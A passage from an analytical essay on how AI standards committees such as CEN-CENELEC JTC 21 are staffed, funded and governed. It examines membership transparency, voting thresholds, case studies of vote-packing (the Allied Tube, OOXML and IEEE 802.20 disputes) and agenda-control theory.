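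The Commission put the number of experts on JTC 21 itself at more than 200, so the search missed at least a quarter of them. Corporate Europe Observatory also could not confirm every membership that people claimed. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act seem more likely than civil servants to report their membership online, because they have a good reason to advertise a seat on LinkedIn and civil servants have hardly any, though the Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports.

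In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025.

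The membership could have changed in between, but how consultants were counted could explain the difference on its own. Without the 24 consultants, industry's share of Corporate Europe Observatory's list falls from 55% to 38%. If many self-employed consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, both sides could be right. Outsiders can't check, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave neither the exact share nor the response rate.

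A headcount is a weak measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A 9% share of the headcount would badly understate civil society's influence if two of those five writers came from it, and overstate it if none did. A better measure would be who proposed each change to a draft and which changes the committee accepted.

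### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It cited the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission as a model.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that JTC 21 has to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with court rulings that require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

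The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, that rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise. This is a good argument against copying the rule, but not against disclosing experts' employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said it didn't hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

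Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and the standards get a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

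The campaigners therefore lost on whether the Commission had acted improperly but won some support on secrecy, though the suggestions don't oblige anyone to publish a membership list. Meanwhile, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported that the Commission had cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management, so companies that follow it now benefit from a legal presumption of conformity.

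ANSI's rules show that disclosure is workable. Any interested party can ask for each committee member's name, affiliation and interest category, and members who sit as individuals must disclose their sponsors. An AI committee could publish the same information on its website, since outsiders can't tell whether the committee is balanced without it.

### What taking part costs

Open membership doesn't help people who can't spare the time. JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, held its 13th plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The meeting lasted four days and drew about 200 registrations, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee has met about three times a year since it was set up. At four days each, plenaries take about 12 days a year before travel, and most of the drafting happens between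 them, in working groups.

Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and companies that want a place in a national delegation usually pay a membership fee to the national body. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering feedback while also taking part in meetings is a full-time job. A large company can spread this work over several employees, some of whom have decades of practice. Another non-profit expert waited nine months to get access to the documents.

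The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise be missing. On average, the Commission gives them these amounts each year for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
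| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The public funding totals about €4.2 million, and some of the organisations that receive it lead groups as well as attend them. SBS, a small-business organisation, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, which produced the first standard that the Commission cited. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, which produced the questionnaire about membership. ANEC has experts in every working group.

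ECOS, by contrast, mostly monitors the AI work, although its grant is more than twice as large as ETUC's. That may be sensible for an environmental group, but it shows that general funding for standards doesn't guarantee active participation in AI standards work. A funder who wants civil society to take part should pay for that work specifically, as the Commission has done with some separate grants.

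None of the four organisations has a vote on the finished standards. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. This is plausible, but they were judging their own work. The public money has clearly bought access and some leading positions, but its effect on the text is much less certain.

The two sides also disagree about whether the money is enough. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, while the campaigners say it is often insufficient. Both could be right, because a grant can pay for all of a small team's work and still leave it with far less capacity than Microsoft's team.

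### The cartel objection

The European dispute is mostly between companies and everyone else. In North America, some of the sharpest criticism has come from a smaller company, Cohere, whose head, Aidan Gomez, made the "cartel" accusation. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes a blog post in which Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails. He disputes who gets a say in writing them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

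Large companies could unintentionally write rules that only they can afford, because much of the cost of a safety test doesn't depend on the developer's size. If a test costs $2 million per model, it adds 1% to the cost of a $200 million training run and doubles the cost of a $2 million one. The engineers who write the test may never notice this problem, because everyone they work with can easily pay.

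Developers of open-weight models face a further problem because they publish the model's parameters for anyone to download and run. A standard might require developers to watch for misuse and cut off offending users, which is feasible when the model runs on the company's own servers but impossible once the weights are published. A committee without open-weight developers could write that requirement simply because it suits how its own members work. The committee may still decide that some models are too dangerous to publish, but it should do so openly rather than as an unintended effect of a monitoring rule.

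Gomez has a commercial interest in this objection, since Cohere competes with the companies he accuses, but that doesn't make him wrong. Cohere later backed the Paris call for common technical standards, so he doesn't seem to oppose standards in general. There are three replies to the objection.

The first, which is part of Hassabis's proposal, is to exempt every model below the frontier. This would spare most small developers completely, but a company about to cross the threshold would suddenly face the full cost of rules that its larger rivals wrote. Customers may also start to demand the standard from exempt companies, because buyers like a simple certificate. An exemption is worth having, but it addresses only the complaint about cost, not Gomez's question about who writes the rules.

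The committee could also reserve seats for open-weight developers. With one or two seats out of 12, they wouldn't win many votes, but they would see drafts early and could point out clauses they can't follow. The committee would have to be careful about who fills these seats. Meta, for example, has published open models, but it is one of the richest companies in the world and could hardly represent a start-up with a tight budget. Letting the smaller developers elect the holders would be safer than letting the committee pick them.

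The third reply is to admit members by published criteria that leave the existing members no discretion. The Frontier Model Forum asked applicants for a strong commitment to safety, which founders can interpret as strictly as they like. A better rule would offer a seat to any developer as soon as one of its models falls within the standard's scope. Every company that has to follow the standard would then have a chance to amend it. The committee should also let developers close to the threshold comment on drafts, since the standard will apply to them next.

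The third reply best answers the objection because it removes the founders' power over their competitors. But it also makes the committee harder to balance. If industry is capped at one-third of the seats, each new developer requires two more members from outside the industry, and those are the members who struggle to pay. More seats for companies also wouldn't satisfy critics such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who told an AI safety event in Washington that the world needs binding international rules, not voluntary industry standards.

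Whichever reply a committee chooses, it could publish a simple estimate before each vote of what compliance would cost the smallest developer in scope, as a share of that developer's training spending.

### Industry money and neutral money

Hassabis wrote that funding for his proposed body would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. Nguyen and colleagues would let developers pay for the testing tools but not for the body that writes the specifications. Hassabis's reasons apply mainly to running tests, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

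Writing specifications is much cheaper. On the committee of 12 described earlier, eight members come from outside the developers. Paying each of them €100,000 a year for half their time, plus €20,000 for travel, would cost €960,000 a year, less than a quarter of what the EU already gives its four organisations. The committee would also need staff and would have to try out draft tests on real models, for which developers could lend access and computing power. The total would still be small compared with the billions the industry spends on data centres, so lack of money is a poor reason for letting developers pay the people who decide what counts as safe.

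The case against industry money is mostly about incentives. If three companies provide the whole budget, each can threaten to leave when it dislikes a draft, and staff will know this even if nobody says it. Staff might not give in, and Europe offers no direct comparison because companies there fund the work mainly by sending their own employees. They also sponsor meetings. Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. Neither event is evidence that a company changed a standard, but academics and civil society groups publicly criticized the Turin sponsorship.

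Governments that fund the work can cut its budget or attach political conditions. Selling the finished standards, as CEN and CENELEC do, raises money but gives the publisher a financial reason to keep documents secret. The Commission relied on that reason when it argued against releasing drafts.

A compulsory levy on developers is probably the best way to pay the people who write the specifications. Each company would pay a share based on its revenue, fixed for several years, into a fund controlled by someone outside the industry. The money would still come from industry, so it wouldn't meet the strict condition that Nguyen and colleagues set. But no company could withhold its payment to influence a vote, and small developers would pay little. If no law required the levy, it would need a contract that companies can't leave early. If members instead choose each year whether to renew their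 contributions, outsiders should watch for renewals that fall just before the committee votes on a threshold.

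## Choosing the voting rule

Even a well-funded seat gives a member little influence if the other members can always outvote it. Developers with five of nine seats may be able to write a standard alone or only block others from writing one, depending on how many votes a draft needs. A higher threshold can also slow the work, because it lets smaller groups hold up a draft.

### A committee of nine

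Suppose a committee has five developers, two regulators and two independent experts, with one vote each. The blocking minority is the smallest number of votes that can stop a draft.

| Votes needed | Who can adopt a draft | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The developers alone | Any five members |
| 6 | The developers and one other member | Any four members |
| 7 | The developers and two other members | Any three members |
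| 5, with a majority in each group | Three developers, both regulators and both experts | One regulator, one expert or three developers |

If a draft needs five votes to pass, the four regulators and experts can't block it on their own. If it needs six, they can block a weak draft by voting together, but any four developers can also block a strict one. If it needs seven, three developers can do so. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder for developers to adopt a weak standard, but easier for them to prevent any standard from being adopted.

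Requiring a majority in each group would give each of the two regulators and each of the two experts a veto, because a majority of two is two. The experts' vetoes may be worse, because a company that wants to block a draft would have to win over only one person. Giving each group at least three seats would avoid this. The committee could instead require support from at least half of each group, so that only one regulator and one expert would have to agree.

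No voting threshold can make up for giving one group too many seats. To keep developers from adopting or blocking a standard alone, the threshold has to be higher than their number of seats but no higher than the number everyone else holds. This is impossible with five developers on a committee of nine, because the threshold would have to be above five and no higher than four. With three developers out of nine, a threshold of six works. ANSI's one-third limit on each interest category for safety standards and a two-thirds vote are therefore much weaker alone than together.

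Absences can undo this. Many committees require two-thirds of the votes cast, which is six if all nine members vote. If both experts miss the ballot, the five developers have 71% of the seven votes, enough to pass a draft on their own. A three-quarters quorum wouldn't prevent this, since seven of nine is 78%. Members who struggle to pay for attendance are the most likely to be absent. Requiring two-thirds of all nine seats would solve the problem, but members could then block a draft by staying away. To discourage that, a committee could suspend the vote of anyone who misses two ballots in a row, as long as it has paid for their time.

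Whether members want to block a standard also depends on what applies if the committee adopts nothing. For most frontier safety tests today, that is each developer's own policy, which the developer presumably likes. If a regulator's stricter test applied instead, the same three developers would have a reason to agree on a standard.

### What the main standards bodies require

None of the large standards bodies relies on a bare majority of members to approve a full standard.

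| Body | Who votes | What a standard needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National standards bodies | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the voting members' population |
| CENELEC | National standards bodies | More than half of votes, and 71% of weighted votes |
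| IEEE | Individuals or organisations | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% of yes and no votes in favour |
| NERC | Members of ten industry segments | 75% of the ballot pool responding, and two-thirds of the weighted segment vote |

IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, requires abstentions to stay below 30% of returned ballots. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the power grid.

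ISO and IEC now share one rulebook, which was due to take effect on 5 October 2026 (Rossi, 2026, *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*). Its two-part test for approving a draft also counts votes from national bodies that haven't joined the committee as participating members (ISO/IEC, 2026). Suppose participating members vote 20 to 10 in favour of a draft, and ten other national bodies also vote. The draft passes only if all ten support it, because no more than a quarter of all votes can be against, and the 10 no votes are already a quarter of the 40 cast.

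Abstentions don't count, and a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. A yes vote needs no reason. The comment requirement stops a country from blocking a standard for purely commercial reasons without at least finding a technical argument. But it also makes opposing a draft more work than supporting it, so a national body with no specialists can easily approve a text that nobody there has read.

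The procedure is slow even when everyone agrees. The two ballots last 12 weeks and six weeks, and drafting, comments and editing take additional time. Hassabis proposed replacing a set of test tasks each quarter, which a committee couldn't do if every change needed both ballots. It would have to vote on the method and let staff or a small expert group choose the tasks.

The European rules, in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), give large countries more weight. Votes on standards that the European Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act, are counted twice, once for all members and once for only the "Blue-type" members, broadly the national bodies of EU and EFTA countries. A draft that passes only the Blue-type count is still adopted. If a draft passes only the count of all members, the technical board discusses it, and if there is no consensus, the Blue-type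 members decide by weighted vote.

In a CEN vote, countries with more than 35% of the population can block a draft. On current populations, Germany, France and the Netherlands just about reach that share in the Blue-type count if everyone votes. A company with staff in several national delegations might need to persuade only these three to block a draft. Anyone watching for undue influence on the AI Act's standards should look first at the national committees in the largest countries.

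### NERC's weighted segment vote

Electricity companies use a system closer to what a shared AI committee might need, because members vote in groups that count equally. NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and regulators. Its *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) says that no two interest categories should dominate the process and no single one should be able to defeat a standard.

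NERC (2025) gives the formula. For each segment, it divides the yes votes by the yes votes plus the no votes that came with comments. This is the segment's approval share. A segment with ten or more such votes has a weight of 1, and a smaller one has a weight of 0.1 per vote. The result is

approval = sum of (weight × approval share) ÷ sum of weights

and it has to reach two-thirds. At least 75% of the ballot pool also has to respond, although an abstention counts as a response.

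NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) works through a hypothetical ballot with these votes:

| Segment | Yes | No | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Retail suppliers | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Transmission-dependent utilities | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
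| Government bodies | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |

Large and small customers cast neither yes nor no votes, so the calculation excludes their two segments. The other eight shares add up to 5.491, and dividing by 8 gives 68.6%. The standard passes narrowly, although a simple headcount would have given 75% in favour.

A vote in a small segment counts for far more than a vote in a large one. The standard would fail if three of the seven generators in favour switched sides, but it would take 38 transmission owners switching to have the same effect. This weighting is deliberate, since otherwise the 240 transmission owners could outvote the 17 generators on rules that only generators have to follow. But it also gives companies a reason to focus their lobbying on the small segments.

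NERC gives less weight to segments with fewer than ten votes, so that a single voter in an otherwise empty segment doesn't have as much influence as all the transmission owners combined. But this also reduces the influence of interests with few active voters, which are often the ones with the least money. Four of NERC's ten segments have never reached full weight, and the customers' segments are chronically short of members. A civil society segment on an AI committee could easily have the same problem.

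Even this formula is ambiguous. NERC's written rule divides by the number of segments voting, while its worked example for small segments divides by the sum of the segments' weights, as above. In that example, dividing by the number of segments instead would lower the result from 83% to 68%. A committee that adopts a weighted vote should write out the calculation and test it on invented ballots before anyone has a stake in the result.

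NERC's task force found a bigger problem in July 2025. A company and its affiliates get one vote in every segment for which they qualify, so a utility that owns power lines, generates electricity and sells it to households can vote several times, and some of these votes conflict. The same could happen in AI, where one company may train models, rent out computing power and use AI in its products. A committee with interest categories should therefore make each corporate group choose one category to vote in.

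The task force considered replacing the open ballot with a standing group of two representatives from each of 11 sectors, or dropping the ballot in favour of public comments. The draft rules include neither option. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the board accepted more modest recommendations in February 2026. Discussion would move earlier in the process, with ballots at the end to confirm consensus. The draft rules would also merge the customers' segments, merge generators with marketers, and turn the government segment into a broader public-interest one that excludes the authorities that approve the standards. NERC plans to ask its board to approve the changes in spring 2027 and is keeping the old segments until then.

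Merging segments changes who can block a standard. With ten full segments, it takes four united ones to stop a standard that the rest support unanimously. If the mergers leave eight, it takes three. An earlier proposal would have gone much further, and APPA and TAPS (2025), two groups that represent smaller and publicly owned utilities, objected to "collapsing nearly all industry participants into just three segments". They argued that utilities that depend on other companies' power lines have distinct interests and need their own voice. Small AI developers could object similarly to a single category for all developers, because the largest companies might speak for everyone in it.

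NERC's reform aims for speed, but the voting rule may not be the main cause of delay. One of its standards requires companies to report when solar farms and similar plants suddenly disconnect from the grid. The project began in May 2023, and the first draft got 32.34% approval that September. After rounds of redrafting, it reached the board for adoption in June 2026. By contrast, NERC began work on standards for AI data centres and other large computing sites in March 2026, and they passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to the federal regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

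Both projects used the old segments. The data-centre project had a public deadline at the end of 2026, strong support from the board and an extra advisory group that included companies the rules would cover. Its scope also shrank. NERC's draft registration criteria in April covered computing sites from 20 megawatts, but the rules in October started at 50. The change may have been a technical improvement or a concession to reach agreement quickly. A shared AI committee should record the reasons for such changes, because a fast vote on a narrower standard is easy to mistake for a more efficient process.

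WIRAB (2026), which advises NERC on behalf of western states and provinces, warned that "procedural efficiency is not itself a reliability outcome". It wants NERC to judge the reform by how well the resulting standards work. That would be a sensible test for AI standards too, though it takes much longer than measuring the time to a ballot.

### Delay against quality

Slow agreement has some value. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), by the economists Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, models it as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

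Two companies each propose a design. Each knows how good its own design is but not its rival's. Both gain from having a standard, and more from a better one, but the winner gains more than the loser. Neither gains anything until one gives in. The company with the better design has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and its design wins. The committee finds out which design is better without measuring either, but it has to wait for the other company to give up.

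A simple case shows how large that cost can be. Suppose the quality of each design is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Picking one at random straight away gives an average quality of 0.50. Picking the better one straight away would give 0.67, but nobody knows which it is. Let *v* be the winner's extra gain, as a multiple of what the loser gets. In equilibrium, a company with a design of quality *q* gives in once delay has reduced the value of an agreement to (1 − *q*²)^*v* of what it was at the start. Averaging over all pairs of designs gives these results:

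| What the winner gains, compared with the loser | Average value of the standard after delay |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.67 |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.59 |
| Twice as much | 0.53 |
| Three times as much | 0.46 |

Waiting for agreement is better than a coin toss as long as the winner gains less than about 2.4 times as much as the loser. Above that ratio, the delay loses more value than the better choice adds. Increasing the loss from each month of delay doesn't help in this version of the model, because the companies give in sooner but have lost the same share of the value by then.

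Making the outcome matter less to the companies does help, for example through licensing rules that limit what the winner can charge. A neutral participant who can break the deadlock also helps. Suppose the five developers on the committee of nine split three to two over rival containment tests. If the regulators and experts all side with the three, they have seven votes, which is enough under any threshold in the table. If the committee required eight, the other two developers could block a decision indefinitely.

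The model fits a dispute between two versions of a test better than a dispute over whether to have the test. It assumes that everyone loses while there is no standard. That is roughly true for phone networks, where nobody can sell much equipment until the designs work together. But a developer that expects a safety standard to delay its releases may be happy to wait. If it holds out, the other members learn that it dislikes the rule, but not which draft is better. The case for requiring near-unanimity is therefore weaker for safety standards than it is in the model.

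Simcoe tested whether commercial rivalry causes delay in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose working groups write many of the internet's technical standards by rough consensus, without formal votes. His data covered drafts from 1993 to 2003, when the internet grew from a mostly academic network into a big business and the IETF became much slower.

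To measure commercial conflict, Simcoe compared the participants from companies in each working group's email discussions with those from universities and similar organisations, and called the result the "suit-to-beard ratio". Drafts meant to become standards took longer in groups with a higher ratio. Commercial participation didn't have the same effect on documents that the IETF publishes only for information, which nobody has to follow.

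That comparison makes the study convincing, because if commercial groups had just worked on harder technology, or if company engineers were worse at writing, the informational documents should have been delayed too. Companies may still have flocked to the standards that were hardest to agree on. The study supports the claim that money at stake slows down consensus, and the stakes in AI are at least as high. But the IETF has no voting threshold that Simcoe could vary, so the study doesn't show whether a committee should require six votes or seven.

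A lower threshold for documents that expire can limit the harm from delay. ISO and IEC can publish a "Publicly Available Specification" by simple majority when one is urgently needed. It lasts no more than six years, after which the committee has to convert it into another type of document or withdraw it. Six years is far too long for a test of frontier models, but six months might work. The committee of nine could adopt a provisional test with five votes, including at least one regulator's, and require seven votes to make it permanent. If no regulator's vote were required, the developers could keep renewing a weak provisional test on their own.

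### The steel conduit vote

A voting threshold is of little use if a company can bring in as many voters as it needs. The best-known example comes from the National Fire Protection Association, a private US body whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. The Supreme Court described it in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

Electrical wires in buildings often run through pipes called conduits, which used to be made mostly of steel. Indian Head made plastic ones, and in 1980 it proposed that the code approve them. A professional panel of the association agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

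Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, or over $430 per vote. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit.

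The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members supported it by 390 to 164, or about 70%. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples. Allied Tube argued that it was immune because, much like a lobbyist, it had been trying to influence a code that governments adopt. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Companies on an AI committee should therefore not assume that they can pack a vote without antitrust liability just because a regulator may later use the standard.

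The warning sign was a surge in membership shortly before a contested vote, paid for by companies on one side. A cut-off date for joining would have stopped the new members from voting, and the association now gives a vote only to people who have been members for at least 180 days. ISO's rule that a no vote needs technical comments might have helped a little in 1980, but today a company could have an AI model write 230 different objections in a few minutes.

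A nine-seat committee that accepts only companies and named experts can't be packed quite like this. The risk is greater for open committees of the kind ANSI requires. But a developer could try something similar with a small committee by persuading start-ups it funds to apply for seats, so the cut-off date should apply to organisations too.

### The ISO ballots on OOXML

A similar contest took place among countries in 2007 and 2008. Microsoft wanted ISO and IEC to approve Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of its Office programs. Both bodies had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and others supported, and some governments preferred to buy software that used an international standard. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted Microsoft's specification of about 6,000 pages for fast-track approval.

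| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | At most a quarter |

In September the format was five votes short on the first test and failed the second by one vote. National bodies had sent thousands of comments. A five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008 dealt with Ecma's proposed changes. The national bodies then had until the end of March to change their votes, and the format passed.

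In the months before the September vote, about 11 countries moved up to participating membership, which gave their votes more weight, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee before its vote, and the committee backed the format by 25 votes to six. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support if they took part and voted yes, and called this a mistake. The Swedish institute annulled the result, but only because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained. In Norway, officials registered a yes vote in March although most members of the national committee were opposed.

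In the subcommittee on document formats, many of the new members stopped taking part once the vote was over. Ballots on unrelated standards then stalled because too few members responded.

The warning signs were a sudden rise in participating members and new members that had never commented on a draft. The simplest remedy would be to close the list of voters when a proposal arrives and let newcomers vote only on later proposals. National bodies could apply the same rule to their own committees and publish how those committees voted. Publishing the votes would have exposed the Norwegian decision.

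A freeze might not have changed the final result. Long-standing members such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Denmark also moved from no to yes, and some had obtained changes they wanted. Opponents of the format lobbied hard as well. The vote counts alone can't show how much of the shift came from better text and how much from pressure.

This case applies to AI more directly than the others here. SC 42, the international AI committee, uses the same two-part test, and JTC 21 also relies on national votes. The companies with an interest in the result have offices or partners in most of the countries that vote.

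### The suspension of IEEE 802.20

Companies can also gain extra votes through people who already sit on the committee. In the mid-2000s, IEEE's 802.20 working group was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Its members voted as individuals and were supposed to use their own judgement. Qualcomm's technology was at the centre of the leading proposal, and competitors, including Intel, complained that the company had too much influence through consultants who hadn't made clear whom they worked for.

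In June 2006, IEEE's standards board suspended the group, citing a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities. The group restarted that autumn with new leadership and stricter disclosure of affiliations. In 2007 it switched to one vote per organisation, no matter how many people each sent. IEEE approved the standard in 2008, but by then the industry had largely moved on to other technologies.

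When individuals vote, a high approval threshold can let one company block proposals. Suppose a group has 80 voters and needs 75% approval. A company that pays 25 of them holds 31% of the votes and can block any proposal. If the 80 people come from 30 organisations and each organisation has one vote, the same company holds about 3% of the votes.

The warning sign in 802.20 was a bloc of supposedly independent people who kept voting the same way and whose clients nobody had listed. A committee can look for this by publishing each vote by name and comparing the records of members who claim to be independent of each other. Agreement alone proves little, since good engineers often agree on technical questions, but it's a reason to ask who is paying those members.

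Voting by organisation would have prevented the problem only if the consultants' votes had counted as their client's, because even a one-person consultancy is an organisation. An AI committee that votes by organisation could use the 10% revenue threshold suggested earlier for interest categories to identify members who depend on the same company, and give them one vote between them.

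## Controlling the agenda and the draft text

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals a committee votes on, how they are worded and in what order they are taken. Five members voting by simple majority can adopt a strict standard or a lax one without any of them changing their views, depending on who writes the proposal and what happens if it fails. Agenda control gets less attention than seats and votes, partly because much of it looks like office work.

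### A proposal to take or leave

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how many American school districts set their budgets. Officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

The residents can only choose between the proposed budget and the fallback, even if they would prefer a different budget. The worse the fallback is, the larger the budget they will accept. In Oregon, the law tied each district's fallback to what it had spent in 1916. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should have approved larger budgets 60 years later, because their voters faced a worse fallback. The paper proposes this test but doesn't carry it out.

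The same reasoning applies to a safety standard. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, and a committee's five members prefer levels of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80. One member makes a single proposal. If it fails, the default of 0, or no standard, applies. Each member votes for whichever of the two is nearer their preferred level, and accepts the proposal if both are equally near.

The member at 30 will accept anything up to 60, because 60 and 0 are equally far from 30. Similarly, the member at 20 will accept up to 40 and the member at 40 up to 80. The other two will accept anything on the scale.

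| Votes needed | What a proposer who wants 80 gets | What a proposer who wants 20 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 |

If a proposal needs three votes to pass, whoever writes it gets exactly what they want. Requiring more votes restrains the strict proposer but not the lax one, because every member prefers a standard of 20 to none. The stricter members could vote the weak proposal down and demand a better one, but that only works if somebody then proposes it.

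### Choosing the fallback

Now suppose a regulator announces that it will apply its own rule, at 35, unless the committee adopts something else. The members at 20 and 30 prefer 35 to anything stricter, so the strict proposer needs the member at 40, who will accept no more than 45. The lax proposer gets no reduction, because only two members want anything below 35.

With three votes needed, other fallbacks give these results:

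| Default | What a proposer who wants 80 gets | What a proposer who wants 20 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 35 | 45 | 35 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 |

The table shows that a stricter fallback can produce a weaker standard. If the fallback is 60, the members at 20 and 30 dislike it so much that they will readily accept 20. The member at 40 is equally far from 20 and 60, and also accepts 20. A fallback of 100, such as a ban on releasing models until there is a standard, leaves the proposer with as much power as having no fallback.

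If developers are likely to write the proposal, the regulator should therefore set its fallback close to what the middle member wants. If it wants a stricter fallback, it should also make sure adoption needs more votes. If adoption needed four votes, a fallback of 60 would stand.

The EU recently changed what happens if its AI standards are late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were in place, as ETUC reported. Slow drafting would then have delayed the rules, which would have suited any company on the committee that disliked them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the amendment that took effect in July 2026 instead applies the rules from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. Companies will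 have to comply even if the standards are late, which gives them a much better reason to finish drafting. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the committee fails to produce standards.

Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes one issue, one vote, no trading of favours, and a proposer who knows what everyone wants. The last assumption fits a standards committee fairly well, since anyone who has read all the comments on a draft has a good idea of each member's limits. The single vote is less realistic because members of an AI committee would meet for years, and a proposer who exploited the others this way might find them uncooperative on the next standard.

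### The order of the votes

When members disagree only about how strict a standard should be, the middle member's choice beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. But most standards settle several questions at once, and then there may be no option that beats all the others.

Suppose a committee of three large developers, three small developers and three outside experts has to decide what a developer should do when its model fails a containment test. The developer could repeat the test itself, pay an outside laboratory to repeat it, or hold back the model for 60 days. The small developers like the hold because it has no fees, and they like the laboratory least because it is expensive.

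| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | In-house retest | Outside retest | Hold |
| Outside experts | Outside retest | Hold | In-house retest |
| Small developers | Hold | In-house retest | Outside retest |

The in-house retest beats the outside retest by six votes to three. The outside retest beats the hold by the same margin, and the hold beats the in-house retest. Even a two-thirds rule doesn't break this cycle, because each winner has exactly two-thirds of the votes. If the committee compares two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the order decides the result:

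| First vote | Option held back | Winner if members vote for what they prefer | Winner if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house or outside retest | Hold | Hold | Outside retest |
| Outside retest or hold | In-house retest | In-house retest | Hold |
| Hold or in-house retest | Outside retest | Outside retest | In-house retest |

Members who think ahead will sometimes vote against their favourite in the first round to avoid a worse result in the second. This changes which option wins, but the person who sets the order of the votes still picks the winner.

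Majority voting on two or more issues usually has no stable winner. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved much more generally that, in that case, a chair who knows everyone's preferences can design a series of votes that leads from any option to any other, even one that every member likes less than the starting point. McKelvey assumed that members vote for the option they prefer each time, without considering how that vote affects later ones.

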